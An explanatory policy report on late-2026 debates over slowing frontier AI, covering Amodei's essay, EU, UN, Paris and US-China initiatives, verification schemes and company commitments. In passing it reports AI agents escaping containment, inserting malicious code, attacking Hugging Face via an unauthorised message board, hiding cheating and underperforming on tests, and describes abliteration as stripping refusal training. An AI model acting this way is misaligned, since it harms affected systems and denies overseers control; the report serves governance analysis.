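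Coxon insisted that this fear was not a marketing stunt, as some critics had called the one-sentence statement of 2023. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believe. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but admitted that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

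A 10% chance within ten years is about 1% a year if the danger stays constant. Carlsmith's 2022 estimate was also above 10%, but it ran to 2070, which comes to about 0.2% a year. It also covered any permanent loss of human power, including cases in which people survive. Hubinger and Hinton therefore put the annual chance of a narrower disaster roughly five times higher.

None of these figures comes from a calculation that others could check. Mok assumes that the experts are sincere but calls both the percentages and the periods they cover somewhat arbitrary. He suspects that such numbers mostly reinforce the views of people who were already worried. A government can still act on them, as it does on expert judgment about other events that have never happened, but it can't use them to tell whether a safeguard has reduced the risk.

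Asked about extinction on 10 September, President Trump said he had no concerns about it and worried instead about losing the race with China. The European Commission called for global rules the same week, Constantin reported.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, ran to 3,800 words. He warned that rogue agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months, which would be March 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, lists three of his requests:

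1. Competing laboratories should slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities.
2. They should let outside evaluators work inside the companies.
3. They should seek an antitrust exemption in Washington so that they can coordinate.

He also wanted limits on China's access to advanced chips, which mattered a great deal to how the essay went down in Beijing.

Anthropic promised to carry out the request about evaluators without waiting for its rivals, by giving evaluators the same kind of access as an employee, permanently. This goes beyond the Seoul commitments of 2024, under which a company decides how much outsiders may see. An evaluator with this access could notice a worrying result that the company had left out of its report.

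The slowdown is harder to define. Suppose a laboratory has been doubling its training compute every six months and agrees to double it every twelve instead. Outsiders could roughly check this from its chips and electricity use. But better training methods would keep making models more capable, so progress would slow by less than half. To limit capability directly, the companies would need to agree on a test of it, and each would have a reason to prefer a test on which its own model scored low.

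The third request follows from the first, because competitors who agree to hold back their products usually break the law, even if their reason is good.

Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, replied "Dario is right" an hour after the essay came out. He had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the development of frontier AI. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, approved of the direction but said "the details need working through".

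In Mok's account of the replies, none of the three accepted a particular limit or date. Mok thought the replies came so quickly that they almost seemed coordinated, and pointed out that the companies also had competitive, financial and political reasons for their public statements. If all the leaders slowed down, each could spend less on the race. Their fear may still be sincere, but governments have reason to want terms they can check.

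Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing on 15 September that competition already gives laboratories an incentive to build safely. Competition probably discourages companies from releasing chatbots that embarrass their customers. It helps less with extinction risk, because a company that takes a dangerous shortcut keeps the profit if nothing goes wrong, while everyone shares the loss if something does.

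### Von der Leyen's speech

In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen called herself an optimist about AI but said that nobody would unlock its possibilities without dealing with its risks, according to the European Commission's official summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026).

Von der Leyen was more specific about the dangers than European leaders usually are. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* that she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and mentioned agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. She also said the chief executives of the most advanced companies were telling Europe that "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning models that help to build better versions of themselves. She added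 that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too".

Zuckerberg had objected the day before, so the companies were less united than that sentence suggests. Her wording is also narrower than Amodei's request, since he wanted to slow the improvement of frontier models in general.

On policy, she promised three things:

- **A meeting.** The Commission would bring together the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier".
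- **Cooperation between governments.** The EU would work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded partners on evaluating models, verification, early warning and AI security.
- **More industrial AI.** In November the Commission would present initiatives for health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

She named no companies and gave no date for the meeting, according to Stanciuc. Soares and Jahangir took her to mean American laboratories. If they are right, the plan left out the Chinese developers who were only months behind and whose models anyone can download.

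Von der Leyen also argued that Europe could get the most value from frontier AI without developing it. A year earlier, she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. The change made pacing easier to endorse, because a region that no longer aims to lead AI development loses little when the leaders slow down.

### Borrowed words and missing red lines

Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". The official summary bears this out, since it refers to industry efforts that Europe would support, which leaves the companies to decide what pacing means. This is an odd position for a regulator that had gained the power to inspect and fine the same companies six weeks earlier.

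Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness but thought the substance was missing. He wanted Europe to name red lines for AI models, have independent experts evaluate the strongest ones, and explain how it would respond if nobody could show that a system was still "under meaningful human control".

The Code of Practice already provides part of this, though each company sets its own limits. Uuk's last demand goes further than the AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission must establish serious concern before it can order new safeguards, while under Uuk's wording the company would have to show that its system is under control.

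In the same speech, von der Leyen was willing to shift the burden of proof to online platforms, which would have to prove under her proposed EU Kids Act that they are safe for children. Soares and Jahangir expected the proposal to cover AI chatbots too. A company might then have to prove that its chatbot is safe for a 14-year-old before it faces an equally strict test of whether people can control the underlying model.

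A third critic, Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with industry to loosen the EU's digital rules. His complaint is fair for the AI Omnibus as a whole, but the Omnibus did not change the obligations for frontier models.

Members of the European Parliament gave her plan a mixed response, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot make a laboratory in California train its next one more slowly. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, saw the invitation as a sign that Europe wants a say in governing frontier risks. She warned that Europe also needs enough technical expertise of its own, because people learn to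 evaluate advanced systems by working with them.

### What Europe could offer a slowdown

The Commission may be most useful on competition law, which the AI entries in its summary of the speech do not mention. A US antitrust exemption would not protect the laboratories in Europe, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that limit or control "technical development", and it applies to foreign companies if the effects reach the EU.

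The Commission has enforced this ban against carmakers. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though the companies had the technology to do better. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

An agreement between AI laboratories to hold back capabilities looks similar, although its purpose would be to protect the public. The treaty allows a restrictive agreement if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. The first condition is awkward for companies that want to delay progress, because they would have to argue that avoiding a catastrophe counts as a benefit and that safer models are better ones.

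The Commission could give the companies guidance in advance, or decide in the public interest that the ban does not apply. Either way, it could set conditions, such as a common risk threshold or access for its own evaluators, which would partly address both Crider's and Uuk's complaints. Japan, South Korea and China also have competition laws, so an agreement with worldwide effects might need several governments that host no leading American laboratory to tolerate it.

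The AI Act is a weaker tool against the danger von der Leyen singled out. A laboratory can use one model to design the next without releasing either. The Act excludes research done before release, so officials might not learn about a self-improving model until its developer is ready to sell it.

### Whether the laboratories met

By early December, almost half of Amodei's six months had passed, and there was no public report that von der Leyen's meeting had taken place. The Commission was in contact with two of the likely guests, OpenAI and Anthropic, through its formal information requests.

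European leaders held their first summit devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. António Costa, the president of the European Council, had told them they now needed a dedicated discussion at their level. Two outsiders briefed the 27 leaders: Geoffrey Hinton and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, whose company had asked the year before for a two-year delay to the EU's AI rules.

The agenda put competitiveness first, according to The Next Web's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026). The leaders had to discuss their own stalled plan for seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. The Commission had promised to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for these sites, but member states were fighting over how much the next EU budget should spend on competitiveness. As she arrived, von der Leyen talked about using data from Europe's strong manufacturing industry,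 according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026).

The leaders also discussed how to develop AI responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). Four days later the European Commission held another summit, in Brussels, for nearly 1,000 officials, researchers and business people. Its subject was innovation and getting more Europeans to use AI, as the title of the Commission's *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake* shows.

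Europe can consistently build data centres while asking others to slow down, at least while it is well behind the frontier. But the promise to expand computing capacity specified funding amounts and a number of sites, while the promise to support pacing still had no date.

### China and the charge of containment

China's government rejected a slowdown in September, two months after Xi Jinping had called for AI to remain under human control. Chinese press commentary argued that a slowdown would serve to contain China. That charge deserves to be tested, because Amodei asked for restrictions on China's chips in the same essay in which he appealed for safety.

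His earlier writing supports the Chinese interpretation. In a January 2025 essay about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, he defended American export controls and wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might take "a commanding and long-lasting lead". A Chinese official who read that would have reason to see chip limits as part of a plan to win.

The chip limits are also useful during a slowdown. Suppose the best Chinese models are eight months behind, and American labs halve their pace while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Chinese developers would catch up in 16 months. If chip limits also halved China's pace, the gap would never close. American companies would be much more willing to slow down on those terms, which wouldn't require China's agreement.

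This simple calculation probably overstates how fast China would catch up. Developers who are behind learn from the leaders' products and published methods, so they would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed. But the calculation still shows why the chip request is hard to separate from the rest. American laboratories risk losing their lead without it, but including it gives China little reason to see pacing as a shared sacrifice.

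Yet the charge of containment doesn't explain the first two requests. Placing outside evaluators inside Anthropic does nothing to hold back China, and a company that only wanted to beat Chinese competitors would hardly begin by proposing to slow its own work. American opponents of a slowdown made the opposite complaint, that it would give China an advantage. Each complaint is right about a different version of the plan, because a slowdown favours China if there are no chip limits and the United States if the limits are strict.

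Mixed motives behind a warning don't show whether the danger is real. A model that escaped from an American laboratory would threaten people in China too. Well before September, Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zheng Nanning had called for caution about self-improving AI, the danger that von der Leyen described. If the Chinese government shared their concern, it could accept outside evaluation and common limits while refusing the restrictions on chips.

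Many Chinese experts doubt American accounts of runaway agents. Evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face breach could address those doubts, but most of it belongs to American companies, which have commercial and legal reasons not to share it with Chinese researchers.

### South Korea, India and Japan

South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ruled out slowing AI development at home. A slowdown at the leading laboratories would still help the country's own frontier model project, because the models it is trying to match would improve more slowly. But if those laboratories agreed on a fixed limit to capability, South Korea might have to accept the same limit soon after paying to reach it.

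Indian officials said their country had no reason to pause, but that answer leaves open whether India wants the American laboratories to slow down. In October, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for shared principles for evaluating AI, which would make any slowdown easier to check. India can also support evaluation more easily than a limit on capability, since evaluation would not restrict the models that Indian companies buy.

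Japan's cabinet approved its second Basic Plan two months before Amodei's essay. The plan relies on frontier models to find weaknesses in the country's important systems. A slowdown would give Japanese engineers more time to fix those weaknesses, but it could also delay the models that would find the next ones. Whether Japan would benefit depends on whether its defenders or their attackers would otherwise get the better models first.

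Among Japanese companies, SoftBank has the largest stake in the question because it is a major investor in OpenAI. Altman's decision to keep OpenAI private through 2026 delayed SoftBank's chance to sell its shares on a stock market. OpenAI's safety work therefore had a direct cost for SoftBank, which had no public say in the decision.

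## Attempts at an international agreement, September to December 2026

No government can slow down a laboratory in another country, so after the September warnings several governments sought an international agreement. By early December they had produced two declarations, a Canadian plan for a new international board, and a US–China arrangement on AI incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed either declaration.

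### The September call for control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries backed the appeal at its launch. The signatories listed in the full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

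The leaders pointed to AI systems that had got around test safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
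3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing, a stronger word than the governments used at Bletchley or Seoul. But a test is only mandatory if somebody can punish a company for skipping it, and the leaders didn't promise to pass laws of their own. They also left the capability thresholds undefined. If the institution convened states only after a model had crossed a threshold, the dangerous model would already exist.

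Mark Brakel, the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the leaders' call in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) by asking for a more immediate measure, limits on recursive self-improvement. Von der Leyen had singled out this danger in her speech five days earlier, but the leaders had not mentioned it.

China, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and the United States were all missing from the list at the launch. The United States gave the clearest reasons. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement himself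 while his country chairs the G20 group of large economies. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence. France may have preferred its own initiatives, since it was about to host a meeting on the same subject.

### Bengio at the Security Council

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and used it to convene a briefing on frontier AI on the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibility for international security.

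Yoshua Bengio told the ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment that summer, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for a licensing system for frontier AI, which goes well beyond the September call. Under such a system, a developer would presumably need permission in advance.

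Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. Each company could slow down on its own, since no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to train a bigger model next year, but competition law may forbid them from agreeing to do so together.

According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats that need international cooperation. He wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way of reporting them, and agreements that promote AI designed to be safe from the start.

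Three chief executives also spoke, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe.

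Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, worried more about unequal access to AI than about powerful AI itself. He warned against frightening, science-fiction accounts of the technology and recommended open-source tools. But he also made one of the day's most useful practical proposals, which was to require companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions over five days when it reconstructed the July breach.

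Michael Kratsios repeated the White House's objection from New Delhi, warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

The Security Council can impose obligations on every state, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires states to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It could use the same method for Amodei's ban on AI-designed biological weapons. A similar resolution on loss of control would need the consent of both the United States and China, because each has a veto.

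### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly created two permanent bodies for AI in August 2025. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members serve in a personal capacity and cover only non-military AI. They assess existing research and publish an annual report, which should be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. They can also publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects, as they did on the Hugging Face breach.

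The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers compare policies and discuss cooperation. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

Neither body can demand access to a model, inspect a data centre or impose a rule. But both belong to all UN members, so governments that disagree about rules could start from the same facts, and a Chinese official can cite the panel's findings without appearing to accept an American company's account. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the panel's brief on the July breach described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

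Diplomats also discuss AI much more often than they used to. Speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Debate, compared with five statements four years earlier. The Secretary-General had just called runaway AI one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In mid-September, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested an international body for technology modelled on the Financial Stability Board, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G20 created that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018.

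The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for dangers to the financial system, agree on standards and review how well each member applies them. The board publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators require those banks to hold extra capital. Its decisions have no legal force, so it relies on members' promises and pressure from their peers.

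A company that trains a frontier model resembles a very large bank because it keeps the profits while the whole world shares the losses from a disaster. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States all belong to the financial board, so a similar body for AI could include the governments missing from the September call.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country's proposed board would evaluate AI models before their release, The Canadian Press reported. The Financial Stability Board, by contrast, leaves the examination of individual banks to national supervisors. An AI board that ran its own tests would need staff, secure computers and access to unreleased models. It could instead set the tests and have national institutes run them, which would be cheaper but would exclude countries without a capable institute.

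Solomon discussed the idea with other G7 governments on 22 September and had spoken to G20 countries the previous Friday. The G7 has not publicly endorsed the board. On 23 September he told reporters that Canada was working with its partners but suggested that it was not taking the lead, according to The Canadian Press. In November the European non-profit groups behind the open letter on enforcing the AI Act also asked the EU to back the board, as Uuk reported.

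The global tech stability board still did not exist on 3 December, when Solomon said that governments needed to set something up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike the September call, it was signed by several frontier developers as well as governments. It has an introduction and three commitments.

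The signatories committed to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They singled out misuse, especially for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also included risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", which is much clearer than Bletchley's "issues of control". They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository of testing tools.

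A standard format would let a small country compare models tested by different institutes. But each signatory decides which results are sensitive, and this usually includes the most worrying ones, such as instructions for bypassing a safeguard. The signatories also set no common level of acceptable risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

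**Responsibility for every actor.** The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, throughout a model's life. This adds little in the EU, where companies must already obey the AI Act. In a country with no frontier standards, companies have nothing to comply with yet. The clause would matter most if such a country later recognised a standard without passing a law, because the companies would already have promised to follow it.

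The governments recognised a need for legal frameworks to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. If an American company's AI agent disabled a Norwegian hospital, for example, the patients' families would want to know whom they could sue and in which court. The governments did not answer that question or promise a law.

Developers made more specific promises:

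- **Disclosure and testing.** They will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing arrangements.
- **Shutdown.** They will build mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use.
- **Internal governance.** They will work towards clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight. They also recognised the importance of reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

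The shutdown promise is the most relevant to extinction risk because it applies before a model's release, when the AI Act's research exclusion may leave a gap. But the phrase "within their control" excludes escaped copies and downloaded open-weight models. China's "one-click control" has the same limit.

The developers only "acknowledge" a risk from open weights. They mention abliteration, a technique that finds and removes the pattern inside a model associated with refusing requests. Someone who has downloaded a model can use it to remove the safety training. The developers accept that they should address this without losing the benefits of open models, but they do not choose a method.

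**Warnings and incident reports.** The third commitment covers information sharing and rapid alerts. The signatories saw value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing news of "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. Those signs could include near misses, which EU reporting rules mostly leave out. The signatories only agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, whereas in September many leaders had asked UN members to explore creating an institution.

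Governments also committed to offering whistleblowers secure, confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is their easiest promise to check, because an employee can find out whether such a channel exists.

Unlike the September call, the declaration has the companies' signatures, but its wording is weaker. It replaces "mandatory" testing with support for evaluation where appropriate. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts, so they probably accepted the weaker wording to get the companies to sign. Scott (2026) observed in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

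### Who signed and who stayed out

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian list dates from 9 November and carried a note that it was still being updated, while the Dutch list appeared the next morning. Japan and the United Kingdom therefore probably signed, although news reports on 10 November still counted six countries.

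| Government | September call, at launch | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| China | No | No |
| India | No | No |
| Japan | No | On the Dutch list only |
| South Korea | No | No |
| Britain | No | On the Dutch list only |
| United States | No | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| European Commission | Yes | No |

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. That fits Kratsios's position at the Security Council, where he objected to global governance but not to talks. Neither list includes a reason for the absence of China, India and South Korea. China may prefer bodies in which it has more influence, such as the UN and its own proposed cooperation organisation. It is less obvious why India and South Korea would refuse, because the Paris text would require few changes to their laws and includes no request to slow down.

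### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the strongest AI developers, have mostly dealt with each other directly. After a summit in September, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal.

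Even a narrow channel could prevent a disaster. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might think the United States had done it deliberately and retaliate. The White House could quickly call to explain that it had not ordered the attack. That would work only if the company had noticed the escape and told the government, and if Chinese officials believed the explanation.

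Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase Xi had used in July. Neither account includes a limit, a test or a date.

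Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

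The 2026 understanding covers more decisions but is much harder to hold anyone to, because "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or that an officer switches on a system that then chooses its own targets. The understanding also does little about a civilian model that escapes from a laboratory.

### The EU's new push after the midterms

In the US elections of November 2026, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the European Union is renewing its push for a global pact on AI, hoping that a weakened Trump and a backlash against technology companies will make agreement easier.

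Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance of AI, though it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

A Democratic majority in Congress could not make Trump join a pact, because the president negotiates treaties. The Senate must also approve them by a two-thirds majority. Congress could achieve much of the same result with a domestic law requiring American laboratories to do what the EU already asks of them, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

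The G20 is probably the most promising of Virkkunen's routes. Britain will chair it in 2027 and, after the Paris meeting, wanted to take international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). China and India belong to the G20 but not to the G7. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could still block an agreement or reduce it to another declaration.

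### How one country could check another

A government that holds back its companies will want proof that its rival is doing the same. How hard this is to prove depends on what the two governments have promised.

A promise to limit training compute is the easiest to check, because large training runs need buildings, chips and electricity. Suppose two countries agree to cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP per model. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts and performs 4 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it would need about 290 days to reach the limit. Ten such sites working together would need about 29 days. Satellite images, power contracts and chip sales can reveal sites of that size, but they can't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

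Inspectors would need evidence from the chips. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a Harvard researcher, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would also keep records of each training run, and an inspector could repeat part of the run to see whether the records match the snapshot. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

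Inspectors could check a random sample of the snapshots rather than all of them. If a forbidden run produced 1% of the snapshots, the chance that *n* random samples would include at least one from that run is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 95% for 300 samples. This assumes that the inspectors have access to all the chips, which a government with something to hide would refuse.

A promise about capability is harder to check. An international team could test a model in a secure room and record a digital fingerprint of its weights, then later confirm that the company had released the same model. But a company could hide a stronger model, and a model might perform worse on purpose if it recognised the test. Governments would also worry that inspectors might steal the weights or learn how to use the model for hacking.

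Incident reports are even harder to verify when nobody outside the company has been harmed. If an agent escapes its test environment but is caught before it reaches the internet, the only evidence may be in the company's own logs. Whistleblowers would help, and so would mandatory sharing of agent traces, which Delangue has proposed.

The diplomatic texts of late 2026 provide for very little of this:

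| Initiative | Provision for checking |
|---|---|
| September call | UN members should explore an institution able to "enable verification" |
| Technology Stability Board | Would evaluate models before release; no published right of inspection |
| Paris Call | Independent evaluation of companies' models, where appropriate |
| US–China talks | None made public |

Versions of the Paris Call differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include it among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. Canada had endorsed verification in September, so the omission may only reflect an earlier draft. In any case, the governments did not say in their three commitments how one state would verify another's conduct.

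Amodei asked the Security Council for that kind of verification. It would matter most between the United States and China, which have so far agreed to talk about incidents but have not agreed, in any public document, to admit each other's inspectors.

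## Which companies have signed safety declarations and which are absent

Until governments agree on inspections, they depend largely on AI companies' promises. Of twenty prominent AI companies in China, Europe, South Korea, Japan and India, thirteen have signed at least one of five company texts on AI. Only five signed the Seoul commitments, which require a company to stop developing a model if it can't keep the risk below a threshold the company sets.

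### Who signed what

A dash in the table means that no signature is confirmed. The second column lists people who signed the 2023 extinction statement or the 2025 superintelligence statement in their own names; their signatures do not bind their employers. The table includes only one American company, Meta, because it refused to sign the EU Code.

| Company | Leaders or staff, as individuals | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
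|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Tencent | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Baidu | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| ByteDance | – | – | – | Yes, through its cloud business | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Moonshot | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Chief executive, 2025 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| MiniMax | – | Joined later | – | Yes | – | – |
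| Mistral | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Aleph Alpha | – | – | Yes, chapters unclear | – | – | – |
| Samsung | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Naver | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| LG | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| SK | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| SoftBank | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| NTT | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sakana AI | – | – | – | – | – | On the Canadian list only |
| Reliance | – | – | – | – | – | – |
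| TCS | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sarvam AI | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Meta | – | Yes | Refused | – | – | – |

The Seoul column lists the sixteen companies that the UK government announced in May 2024 and those that joined later. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025 that Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined.

The EU column follows the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In September 2026 the list had 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The Commission does not show which chapters the others signed. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the safety chapter is optional for providers that have no model with systemic risk and don't plan one. Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large general models in 2024, so its signature may cover only the transparency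 and copyright chapters.

It is unclear whether Sakana AI is still a signatory to the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada listed it among ten companies on 9 November, but the list on Government.nl the next morning omitted it and added three governments. Sakana may have withdrawn, or someone may have left its name out by mistake.

Several other signatories of the Paris Call are far from building frontier models. Black Forest Labs, for example, generates images, and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters. Two of the largest developers, Google and Meta, had not signed by 10 November, according to Stanciuc.

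Only one of the twenty companies, Sarvam AI, is confirmed to have joined the New Delhi commitments, which have little to do with extinction risk.

### What the Chinese companies promised

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They signed under their registered names, so ByteDance appears as Volcano Engine, its cloud business. It isn't clear whether the commitments also cover the ByteDance team that trains its models.

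The companies made six commitments: to put somebody in charge of AI safety, test models before releasing or updating them, protect their data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public about a model's abilities and limits, and study risks at the frontier.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Chinese text with the Seoul commitments. He found similar and even identical wording, and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese text directly. Unlike the Seoul signatories, the Chinese signatories also promise "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". This matters for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose best-known models anyone can download.

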